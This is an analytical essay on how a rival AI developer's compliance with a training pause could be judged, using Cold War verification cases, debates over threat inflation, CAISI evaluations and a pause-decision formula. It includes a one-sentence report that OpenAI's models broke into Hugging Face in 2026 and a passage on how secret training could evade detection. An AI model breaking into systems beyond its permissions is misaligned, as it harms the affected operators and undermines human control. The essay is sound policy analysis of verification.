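Testers can directly measure how far open-weight Chinese models lag, whereas no American had examined a Soviet ICBM in the 1950s, and CIA scientists had to work out its size and weight from test flights. But unreleased models are as hidden as Soviet launch sites were before the Corona satellites, so estimates could also be too low, as American forecasts of Soviet missiles were later in the 1960s.

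The Corona satellites settled the argument over Soviet missiles because the missiles were visible from above, and the satellites could photograph them without Soviet permission. Satellites are unlikely to settle arguments about a rival's AI capability in the same way. The nearest equivalent for an AI pause would be a record of what the rival's chips had been computing, and getting it would require the rival's consent.

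## Four cases of judging whether a rival had stopped

The bomber and missile gaps were mistakes about how many weapons a rival had. During a pause, the harder question is often whether a rival has stopped, or is keeping to a limit it accepted. Between the 1940s and the 1980s, governments sometimes overestimated what a rival was still doing and sometimes underestimated it. The Allies raced a German atomic bomb project that had largely ended. American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a limit on nuclear tests when it probably hadn't, and for years they failed to see the size of a secret Soviet biological weapons program. During a pause in nuclear testing, they couldn't tell whether the Soviet Union had stopped.

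### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and physicists who had fled Europe for the United States feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead. They had no firm knowledge otherwise, so they assumed that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of the country's industry.

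The German army had concluded by early 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and Germany cut the project back that year to fairly modest research. The US Army took over the American project the same year, so it became a crash program at about the time Germany stopped seriously trying to build a weapon.

The Allies learned this from captured papers. The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, followed the advancing armies across Europe, looking for German physicists, uranium and records. In November 1944 it examined documents in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific head, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The mission later captured the leading physicists. British intelligence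 secretly recorded them in August 1945, and their amazement at the news of Hiroshima is hard to reconcile with a hidden bomb project.

The discovery changed very little. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up, but almost nobody followed him. Fear of a German bomb had done much to start the project, but the war with Japan and the huge uranium and plutonium plants already running gave the United States other reasons to continue. It tested a bomb eight months after the Strasbourg find. The Americans had never promised to stop if Germany did. Developers in a reciprocal pause would have made that promise, though one with an expensive project under way might still look for reasons to continue.

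### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

The moratorium on nuclear tests is the closest precedent for a reciprocal pause. On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin, and possibly to renew the suspension each year. Khrushchev agreed to the talks but not to a moratorium, and Soviet tests continued until 3 November. The United States did not resume testing in response, and neither country tested for almost three years, despite having no treaty or inspectors.

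They had no agreed definition of a test either. In August 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy, August 8* that American laboratories limited the nuclear yield of their experiments to the equivalent of ten pounds of TNT. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had suggested raising the limit to a ton, about 200 times as much. A Soviet analyst who heard about such experiments might well have called them tests.

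A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces sound waves and radioactive debris that distant sensors can pick up. The main evidence of an underground explosion is seismic, because it shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. Analysts have to detect and locate the event, then identify it as a nuclear explosion. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report from Congress's technical advisers, explains why this gets harder as the explosion gets smaller. Small earthquakes and industrial blasts are more common than large ones, and a small test is easier to hide, for example in a large underground cavity that muffles the waves.

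American experts knew about this weakness from the start. In a 1958 report that the State Department has since published, they judged that an agreed detection system would make it very risky for the Soviet Union to improve its weapons by testing, except at small yields. But the two sides never agreed on a system, so none was built. In July 1961 a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky reviewed what the United States could detect alone. The summary, in the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, begins "We do not know" whether the Soviets had tested secretly. The panel thought that a few underground tests in the kiloton range (a kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT) would very likely escape detection, even with better equipment. Some activity looked suspicious, but it was "equally compatible" with work that involved no nuclear tests, so its likelihood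 ratio was 1.

Bundy pointed out that secret testing "is not an absolute matter", since more tests bring more risk of exposure. Suppose each small test had an 80 percent chance of escaping notice. If an agency thought there was a 50 percent chance of one secret test, detecting nothing would lower that only to 44 percent. But a series of ten tests would have only an 11 percent chance of escaping notice completely, if the chances were independent. The panel estimated that Moscow would need at least three to four years of extensive secret testing to gain technological superiority, so American agencies had the best chance of catching the violation that mattered most.

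Officials who accepted the panel's finding still disagreed about what to do. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, confirmed that the intelligence was inconclusive. Harold Brown, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that the Defense Department wanted to resume underground tests as soon as it was politically expedient. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disputed parts of the panel's report. According to the notes to the State Department's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Kennedy asked on 15 August how far the panel, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs differed on the intelligence. If the differences were basic, he wanted them to set out their positions within two weeks.

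On 30 August, a day after that deadline, Moscow announced that it would test again. According to the State Department, Washington had learned of the announcement through intelligence channels before the broadcast, early enough to start drafting a reply. American sensors detected the first explosion about 32 hours after the broadcast.

The Soviet preparations had taken much longer. The CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), a joint estimate written a week after the first explosion, concluded that Soviet leaders had probably decided in late July to resume testing, and that they had been preparing the test site for many months in case they wanted it. Preparations like these are weak evidence of a decision to resume, and Bundy's memorandum discusses when Kennedy might authorize similar work in Nevada.

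Some Americans had judged Soviet intentions well. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, believed that the Soviets were eager to test and hoped the United States would go first. After the Soviets resumed testing, the agencies came to much the same view, but added that Moscow had probably also wanted to frighten the West into concessions over Berlin, which analysts could not have predicted from seismic records.

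The suspicion of secret tests was probably wrong. Russia's official list of Soviet tests, published in 1996, shows none between 3 November 1958 and 1 September 1961. The list comes from the country under suspicion, but by then Russia had much less reason to lie.

The United States tested underground on 15 September. Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada* quotes Kennedy's complaint that the Soviets had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". According to the State Department, the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, ruled out in November any further moratorium on testing without a treaty. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where verification was hardest. According to the National Security Archive, the treaty made underground testing routine.

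### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not approve the treaty for many years, but both countries said they would observe it. The Reagan administration first reported a "likely violation" by the Soviets in 1984 and was still making the charge in 1987. Nobody doubted by then that the Soviets were testing, so the dispute was over whether their tests exceeded 150 kilotons. Alder and Birch would likewise be arguing over a number if they disagreed about whether Birch had reached a trigger.

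Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude, a logarithmic measure of the size of its waves. Roughly,

magnitude = *a* + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield) + *b*

Experts work out the constant *a* from explosions of known yield, and *b* allows for how well the rock under a test site carries the waves. American experts knew the yields of their own tests, so they used Nevada as the standard and set *b* to zero there.

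But Nevada's geology is unusual. The rock deep below the test site is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves strongly. Suppose *b* is 0.35 there, which is close to what many seismologists believed in the 1980s. An analyst who leaves it out overestimates every Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.9. A test of exactly 150 kilotons then looks like one of about 440, and a legal test of 60 kilotons looks like a violation. The US government did make a correction, so the dispute was largely about whether it was big enough.

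Estimates also vary at random. Officials often described their uncertainty as a factor of two, meaning that a test measured at 150 kilotons had a 95 percent chance of a true yield between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that three independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, would together be uncertain by a factor of only 1.5. However, combining methods does not remove an error they share. If none of the three is corrected for the difference in the rock, all three estimates will be too high.

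The best evidence against the accusation came from applying the same methods to American tests. Of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974, about ten had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. About as many American tests appeared to break it. Measurement error alone would produce this result, since about half the tests at exactly 150 kilotons will seem slightly larger. Statistical studies of the Soviet tests concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with the treaty.

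A cheater could still try to hide a few oversized tests among the random errors. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this a poor strategy, because a cheater can't know in advance whether the error will make a test look larger or smaller. Each oversized test gives the other side another chance to measure an unmistakable violation.

The Senate had withheld approval partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately enough. But approval would have required both countries to exchange geological data and information on two calibration explosions for each distinct testing area, which could have improved the measurements. The treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported, so many experts doubted the exchange would help much.

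The two governments addressed this problem in 1988 with a joint experiment. American and Soviet teams measured an explosion in Nevada in August and another in Kazakhstan in September. The American method, CORRTEX, required an electrical cable in a second hole close to the one that held the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed and shorted the cable, and the speed at which this happened indicated the yield. For explosions above 50 kilotons, the method was uncertain by a factor of about 1.3. Seismic stations recorded the same explosions, so experts could finally compare the waves from Kazakhstan with a yield that Americans had measured themselves. Later analysis found that the seismic and cable estimates agreed closely once seismologists allowed for the rock. With new verification rules, the treaty came into force in December 1990.

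### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, took effect in March 1975. Britain had proposed on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators took them out, according to Milton Leitenberg's testimony *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), which draws on his history of the program with Raymond Zilinskas. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own program.

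The program eventually had 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven or eight were plants that together could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to. Amy Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, puts the program's staff at about 65,000. Much of the program belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization, and many Biopreparat sites also made real medicines and veterinary products. Smithson notes that such sites have few distinctive features visible by satellite. Much of the equipment inside could be used for either weapons or civilian products.

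American agencies did get one good clue when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in April 1979. At least 68 people died, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The agencies held satellite images and intercepts from that spring for months without knowing what to look for. After reports of the outbreak reached the West, analysts went back to them and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the site, the National Security Archive recounts.

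The U.S. intelligence agencies' assessment of March 1980, now available as the State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, found a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons program. The State Department dissented, accepting that the accident involved biological weapons stocks but seeing too little evidence that the site was currently producing them. The distinction was reasonable, since germs left over from before the ban could also have escaped. But both views concerned one site in a network of dozens, and the agencies did not learn the network's size for almost ten more years.

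In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the program's main institutes, defected to Britain and described the program. (Zilinskas dates this to March, but Leitenberg and the journalist David Hoffman both say late October.) Soviet records published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show officials deciding to maintain their cover story. When the Foreign Ministry suggested sharing some information about Sverdlovsk, the defense minister objected that this would contradict earlier denials. In August 1990 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was still telling his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

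British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the program had existed and promised to end it, but that September the British and American governments said it was continuing. Talks on access to Russia's military laboratories collapsed in 1996. Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that nobody outside knew whether or when the program had definitively closed.

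No senior insider reached the West in the first 14 years after the ban took effect, which is remarkable for a program of 65,000 people. If each of them had had a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, the West would have heard from about 650 people annually. Most of the staff had little to reveal. Smithson describes four levels of access, and scientists at the second level were told their work was purely defensive. Those who knew more had no free press to approach and good reason to fear the KGB. But secrecy inside the program couldn't prevent every leak. The people who reported the Sverdlovsk accident included a doctor who had spoken to colleagues treating the victims.

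The Soviets, meanwhile, doubted that the American program had stopped, though it had. In August 1972 a delegation led by the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons facilities that were becoming cancer laboratories, and the minister complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, adds that KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the American program was continuing. According to the Soviet account, Washington had closed its laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies, a claim that a tour of empty buildings could not disprove.

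The United States had made the problem worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent send messages claiming that a secret offensive program continued. The White House and the CIA found out only in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

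The effect of the messages is uncertain. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported that the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested they may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. In his later testimony, Leitenberg concluded that they did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, because false reports might have shaped what the Soviets produced without causing them to cheat. Either way, a government that has really stopped needs to make sure its own spies aren't telling the rival otherwise.

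### Which cases resemble a halt in AI training

| Case | Error | What revealed the truth | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | False alarm | Captured documents | More than two years after the cutback |
| Test moratorium | No firm judgment on secret tests, and little warning of the resumption | A Soviet announcement and, much later, a Russian list of tests | Three years for the resumption, about 35 for the list |
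| 150-kiloton limit | Probable false alarm | Better seismology and a joint experiment | More than four years after the first official accusation |
| Soviet biological weapons | Miss | An accident, then a defector | About 14 years after the ban took effect |

All of these delays would be very long in a pause between Alder and Birch. Even the two years or more that the Allies took to discover the German cutback is over three times Birch's original eight-month lag. They also needed an invading army to get the documents, which is not a realistic way to check a pause in peacetime.

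Secret AI training would most resemble the Soviet biological program. A fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax, and a data center can serve customers or train a stronger model. A developer would also have a real business as cover. Very large training runs are less similar because they need more power and cooling than a small laboratory. But an AI developer would need far fewer people than Biopreparat did, leaving fewer potential defectors. Accidents might reveal some AI projects, as the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak helped reveal the Soviet program. The effects of AI incidents can also reach outsiders, as they did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

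Nuclear tests are a much poorer comparison for detecting a violation, because a large explosion unavoidably sends seismic waves to stations in other countries, and training a model produces no similar signal. The end of the moratorium is more relevant, because a developer that had kept its chips running on other work could restart training with even less visible preparation than the Soviets needed to resume testing.

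A dispute much like the one over yields could arise over a rival's computing power. Suppose Alder estimates Birch's computing power from its electricity use, and assumes that Birch's chips are as efficient as its own. If Birch's chips do only half as many calculations per unit of electricity, Alder will overestimate Birch's computing power by a factor of two. Taking more readings won't help, because every estimate will contain the same error. Alder could correct it by measuring one of Birch's data centers directly, but, as in Kazakhstan, Alder's engineers would need permission to bring in their equipment.

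## Threat inflation, its opposite, and the safeguards against both

An estimate can also be wrong because the people who make it or repeat it gain from a particular answer. Threat inflation means presenting a rival as more capable or more hostile than the evidence supports. It seldom requires lying, since several people can each make a defensible choice and together produce a figure that none of them would have defended on its own.

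### How honest choices distort an estimate

Caspar Weinberger, US secretary of defense from 1981 to 1987, favored assuming the worst about Soviet forces because he thought the country couldn't risk being wrong. "You should always use a worst-case analysis in this business," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

When analysts multiply worst-case estimates together, the result is much less likely than any of the individual worst cases. Suppose Alder wants to know how large a model Birch could train in secret. One analyst estimates the number of chips, another how fast they run, and a third how long the run could last. To be safe, each submits double their middle estimate, a figure with only a 10 percent chance of being too low. Multiplying the three figures gives a training run eight times the middle estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic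 scale, the chance that Birch could manage a run that large is about 1 percent. A total with a 10 percent chance of being too low would be only 3.3 times the middle estimate.

The choice of measure can matter just as much. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nine tests in five subjects, and the size of GPT-5.5's lead depends on how one averages the scores.

| Tests averaged | GPT-5.5's lead |
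|---|---|
| The three on which V4 Pro did worst | 35 points |
| The other six | 4 points |
| All nine, counted equally | 14 points |
| All nine, with each subject counted equally | 20 points |

All four figures are correct. CAISI charted the first group of tests beside those DeepSeek had chosen. The caption explains that the first group contains the tests on which V4 Pro lags, but anyone who copied the chart without the caption would make the gap look more than twice as large as it is across all nine tests.

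The choice of unit can mislead in the same way. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. The best score on Epoch AI's index was then about 170 and rising by 14 points a year, so a model scoring 3 percent lower would be more than four months behind. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) adds that Chinese developers are also competing on things other than frontier performance, so no single gap describes how well they are doing by their own standards.

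Headlines can overstate the evidence behind them. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. It relied on tests by Arena, an AI evaluator, that put K3 ahead of the best American models at front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. But the article also says K3 had caught up with models that defined the frontier "just weeks ago", so it was still weeks behind. Six days later, the British and American testing institutes reported that K3 was well behind at hacking.

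Selective release is harder to notice, because readers don't see what is missing. CAISI points out that when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it published coding results but none for hacking or for resistance to hijacking. Z.ai went public in January at a value of $7 billion and was worth about $65 billion by July, so it had a lot to lose from a bad score. Governments release selectively too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attached a classified annex to its November report on Chinese models, and outsiders can't tell whether the annex strengthens or complicates the public findings.

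Repetition can turn a guess into an accepted fact. For example, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, but people repeating the claim can easily drop "may" and "up to".

Some people are paid to repeat claims about a rival's threat. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarizes a May 2026 Wired investigation into Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to a political fundraising group with prominent backers in the US technology industry. The campaign reportedly paid social media influencers to promote American AI and encouraged them to discuss the risks of Chinese progress for jobs, privacy and national security. Even a hundred such posts add almost nothing to the evidence because they come from the same source, though the payment doesn't make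 the claim false.

### Who gains from which estimate

Most of the parties to the debate can use a high estimate of Chinese AI for one purpose and a low one for another.

| Who | What they can argue if China looks close | What they can argue if China looks far behind |
|---|---|---|
| American developers opposing regulation | New rules would hand China the lead | American models are worth their higher price |
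| American developers seeking export controls | Washington must act now | Controls work, so tighter ones would work better |
| Chip sellers | Controls have failed | Sales wouldn't endanger the American lead |
| US agencies and committees | They need more money and powers | Their policies are succeeding |
| Chinese developers | Customers and investors should choose them | They need more chips and pose no threat |
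| Chinese officials | Controls are futile | China is too far behind to accept limits |

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) uses both kinds of argument. The company, which has an interest in export controls, describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in model intelligence, which makes action urgent, but so short of compute that the right policies might lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. These claims are compatible, since a country can have good models and too few chips. Anthropic is less even-handed with its Chinese sources. It suspects that officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence Washington, yet it treats executives' complaints about chip shortages as confirmation that the controls work, even though those executives also have a motive, since they want to buy more chips.

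Nvidia wants to sell its AI chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, then said in a statement soon afterwards that China was nanoseconds behind the United States. Both remarks suit the company's argument against export controls.

The House Homeland Security Committee finds that "near-frontier performance" is helping Chinese models spread through the American economy, and that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The first finding supports the committee's call to build an American alternative, and the second supports its call to punish extraction. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favored a low estimate of Chinese capability in September 2025, when he said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that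 "American AI dominates" and credited President Trump's AI plan for the evaluation.

Chinese commentators can be just as selective. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) republished a translated report by the Center for a New American Security, which put China three to 12 months behind but catching up quickly. The editors accept that assessment, presenting it in the headline as a rare admission by American hawks that they are losing ground, but their introduction dismisses the report's security warnings as lobbying for measures against China.

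### CAISI's independence

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* criticized CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro was eight months behind, remarking that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI's chart showed the gap between the United States and China widening, whereas Artificial Analysis's index showed it staying roughly constant.

CAISI answered that it had fixed its tests beforehand, which rules out picking the ones on which V4 Pro happened to do badly. But a neutral group might still have picked different tests, since an evaluator can often guess where a model will be weak.

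Results that didn't suit Washington are better evidence of CAISI's honesty. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one. By the following May it had found the reverse, with DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests. It also reran one of DeepSeek's own published tests to check that a faulty setup wasn't lowering V4 Pro's scores, which an agency that only wanted to make Chinese models look bad would be unlikely to do.

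The White House's treatment of CAISI is more worrying. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the administration removed director Collin Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that his successor had resigned after three months.

In June, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported that officials had told CAISI to keep its assessments private while they set up a classified process. CAISI still published results for two Chinese models in July, so the order can't have been absolute. But by November it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation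 and Standards for Super Intelligence, and reports that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

None of this shows that anybody changed a score. But critics could compare the eight-month figure with other tests because CAISI had published it, and they can't do that with a figure that only officials see.

### Forecasts that were too low

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, has compared claims about AI with the bomber and missile gaps. He set up two military AI organizations, Project Maven and the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, as he recounts in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* (2023). Alarm about foreign AI tends to help such organizations, so his skepticism deserves some weight.

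The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* applies the same comparison to warnings of an "AI gap". It cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that advances in AI are fairly easy to fake and that other countries might then spend heavily trying to match something that doesn't exist. The article, published several years ago, also argued that the United States and its allies dominated chips, talent and high-impact research. Chinese models have since come within months of American ones.

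After overestimating Soviet forces in the bomber and missile gaps, American officials often underestimated them. In 1974 the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed the common belief that officials always overestimated the Soviet Union. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, he compared 51 forecasts that defense secretaries had given Congress since the early 1960s with what the Soviets later deployed. The low end of the forecast range never exceeded the actual number, the middle exceeded it twice, and the high end reached it only nine times. If the forecasts had been unbiased, the middle would have been too high about half the time.

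The Soviet Union had 91 intercontinental missile launchers in mid-1963 and about 1,500 by the early 1970s, compared with 1,054 in the United States. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) attributes the inflated forecasts of the 1950s to mirror-imaging, in which analysts assume that a rival will behave as their own country would. Mirror-imaging may also explain the low forecasts of the 1960s. The United States had decided that about 1,000 missiles were enough, and many Americans expected the Soviets to stop at or below that number.

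Critics replied that Wohlstetter had begun counting just after the missile gap, which left out the two most famous overestimates. He had also counted only bombers and missile launchers, leaving out Soviet missile defenses, which some American officials greatly overestimated in the same years. Many of his 51 forecasts concerned the same missiles in successive years, so they were far fewer than 51 independent mistakes. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, accepted Wohlstetter's complaint that the phrase "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but thought the public was partly justified in using it, since each country followed the other's weapons programs almost desperately.

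Wohlstetter's main point holds despite these replies. The errors changed direction within a few years, so an analyst who marks down every estimate of Chinese AI because of the missile gap could repeat the underestimates of the 1960s. Officials who had negotiated a pause would also have a reason to favor low estimates and doubt signs of a violation, because they would look foolish if the pause failed.

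### Team B

By the mid-1970s many critics thought US intelligence agencies were complacent about Soviet forces. In April 1976 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, again proposed that a rival group review the agencies' evidence. George H. W. Bush, then CIA director, approved the experiment in May over the objections of his top analysts. Fandom's *Team B* counts 16 outside experts in three groups. One studied Soviet low-altitude air defenses and another studied missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is the group people usually mean by "Team B".

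Pipes's group complained that the agencies counted weapons without asking what Moscow wanted them for. It argued that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. This view led it to suggest that the Soviets might already have deployed a new way to detect submarines without using sound, though it had found no sign of one, and to predict 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the actual number. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and CIA analyst, later wrote that, given the group's assumptions, it was "not surprising that it came up with more ominous findings", as quoted in Powerbase's *Team B*.

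Soviet evidence later contradicted the central claim. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes a 1968 Soviet Defense Ministry study showing that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. William Burr of the National Security Archive concludes from the interviews that the agencies' own analysts also misunderstood Soviet nuclear thinking.

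Team B was not alone in fearing a Soviet first strike. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, notes that some intelligence projections gave the Soviets as many as 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, more than twice the number they had. He explains that the agencies' official estimates of missile accuracy and of how well silos could withstand an attack persuaded many Americans that Moscow could destroy their missiles on the ground, but argues that it never had that ability. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, a hostile account, adds that Soviet military production had begun to stagnate by the mid-1970s and that Team B dismissed the trend.

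The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the exercise but chose not to judge which side was right. *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* called outside review legitimate and credited the outsiders with some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. It mainly objected that Bush and the advisory board had set up the group on objectives to represent only one segment of opinion. Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes the members as "outsiders not known for underestimating the Soviet threat", and nobody appointed a group inclined to think the official estimates were too high.

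Team B still has defenders. National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) endorses Team B's criticism that the agencies looked at each Soviet weapons program in isolation and let rivalries between departments affect their judgments. That criticism has some merit, and the agencies had forecast too few missiles for years. But the group's influence came partly from repetition. The Los Angeles Times notes that Pipes and two of his colleagues helped lead the Committee on the Present Danger, a lobbying group that issued similar warnings. Readers who saw both sets of warnings might have taken them for independent judgments.

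### How well the safeguards have worked

Separating estimators from the people whose budgets depend on the estimate has a good but limited record. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Rewards of Being Wrong* describes how the Strategic Air Command won control of nuclear war planning in 1960. In its computer simulations, the command then found new weaknesses in the Navy's carriers and submarines, which strengthened the case for more bombers. The CIA, which did not buy bombers, corrected the bomber count but still overestimated Soviet missiles.

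CAISI doesn't buy weapons, but its duties include advancing American leadership in AI, and it is the industry's main contact in government. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. The proposal addresses companies' safety claims, which still depend on tests that the companies run themselves or give to vendors they choose. A similar arrangement could protect tests of foreign models if the government couldn't cut off funding after an unwelcome result.

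Rival teams have a mixed record. They can catch technical mistakes, as the Senate committee found, but a team chosen for its opinions will probably repeat those opinions in its findings. Appointing two outside teams with opposite leanings would be fairer. Each should have to make forecasts that could be proved wrong within a year or two, so that the teams aren't judged only on how persuasive they are.

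Dissents included in an estimate can be more accurate than the estimate itself, as the Army's and Navy's were on Soviet missiles. But few people acted on those dissents, and the public couldn't read them for years. Including a dissent takes almost no effort, but it helps only if the decision-maker reads it. Dissents also provide a record of who was right, which makes it easier to judge whom to trust next time.

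Wohlstetter's study shows the value of scoring old forecasts, since no single estimate would have revealed a bias that lasted a decade. The main weakness of this method, as the dispute over his starting date shows, is that the scorer can choose the period. An agency can avoid this by listing the forecasts it will score before anyone knows the outcomes. For example, someone could write down a test and a deadline for Ahmed's nine-month warning, then score it within a year or so.

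Releasing the data is probably the most useful safeguard for AI, and Cold War analysts didn't have it. Anyone with suitable servers can download V4 Pro and repeat seven of CAISI's nine tests. GPT-5.5 leads by an average of 9 points on those seven and 34 on the two private tests, so outsiders can't check about half of the total gap. CAISI could publish the private questions once it retires them, or have a foreign institute run the private tests independently. It has already worked with the British institute on Kimi K3. For a pause with China, however, British results would do little to persuade the Chinese government, which would need a tester it had helped choose.

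## Deciding whether to pause, continue or resume on an uncertain estimate

Whether Alder should stay paused, given a 38 percent chance that Birch has paused, depends on how much it would lose by staying paused if Birch has not paused and by resuming if Birch has.

Let p be the probability that Birch has paused. Let G be what Alder gains by pausing, compared with continuing, if Birch has paused too. Let L be what Alder loses by pausing, compared with continuing, if Birch is still training. On average, pausing is better than continuing by

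p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when p × (L + G) is greater than L, so Alder should pause if p is above

p* = L ÷ (L + G)

The threshold is 75 percent if L is 3 and G is 1, and 25 percent if L is 1 and G is 3. It depends only on the ratio of L to G, so the units don't matter.

Two advisers can both accept the 38 percent estimate and still disagree about what to do. The first, like Vance, mostly fears living under a rival's AI, and puts L at 3 and G at 1. The second mostly fears that hurried development will end in disaster, and puts L at 1 and G at 3. The first should favor resuming and the second should favor staying paused, though neither has misread the intelligence. Better intelligence might not settle their disagreement. If the insider turned out to be a fraud, the probability of a pause would rise to 71 percent, which is still below the first adviser's threshold and above the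 second's. Learning this would change the decision only for someone whose threshold lies between 38 and 71 percent.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, holds an extreme version of the second view. Its staff Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Someone who agrees will think G is huge and may also think L is small, because a rival that builds an AI it can't control hasn't won anything. But Scher and colleagues don't think the US would achieve much by pausing alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

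Alder can decide again next month, so the choice is less final than the formula makes it look. The first adviser might put the loss from one more month of pausing at only 0.5 if Birch is cheating. Resuming would still forfeit a gain of 1 if Birch isn't cheating, since Birch would probably resume in reply. Waiting a month is then better if the chance that Birch is complying is above 33 percent, so even the first adviser should wait. But the same argument will apply next month, and if Birch is cheating, the losses will reach the original 3 after six months.

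### How much lead a late discovery costs

Suppose Alder estimates that it is eight months ahead of Birch when the pause begins. If Birch secretly keeps training at its usual speed and Alder takes five months to notice, Alder will still be three months ahead if its estimate was right. If the true lead was only four months, Alder will be one month behind when it finds out. Both leads fall within the range of estimates that analysts published for Chinese models in spring 2026, so a government could easily believe it was eight months ahead when it was only four.

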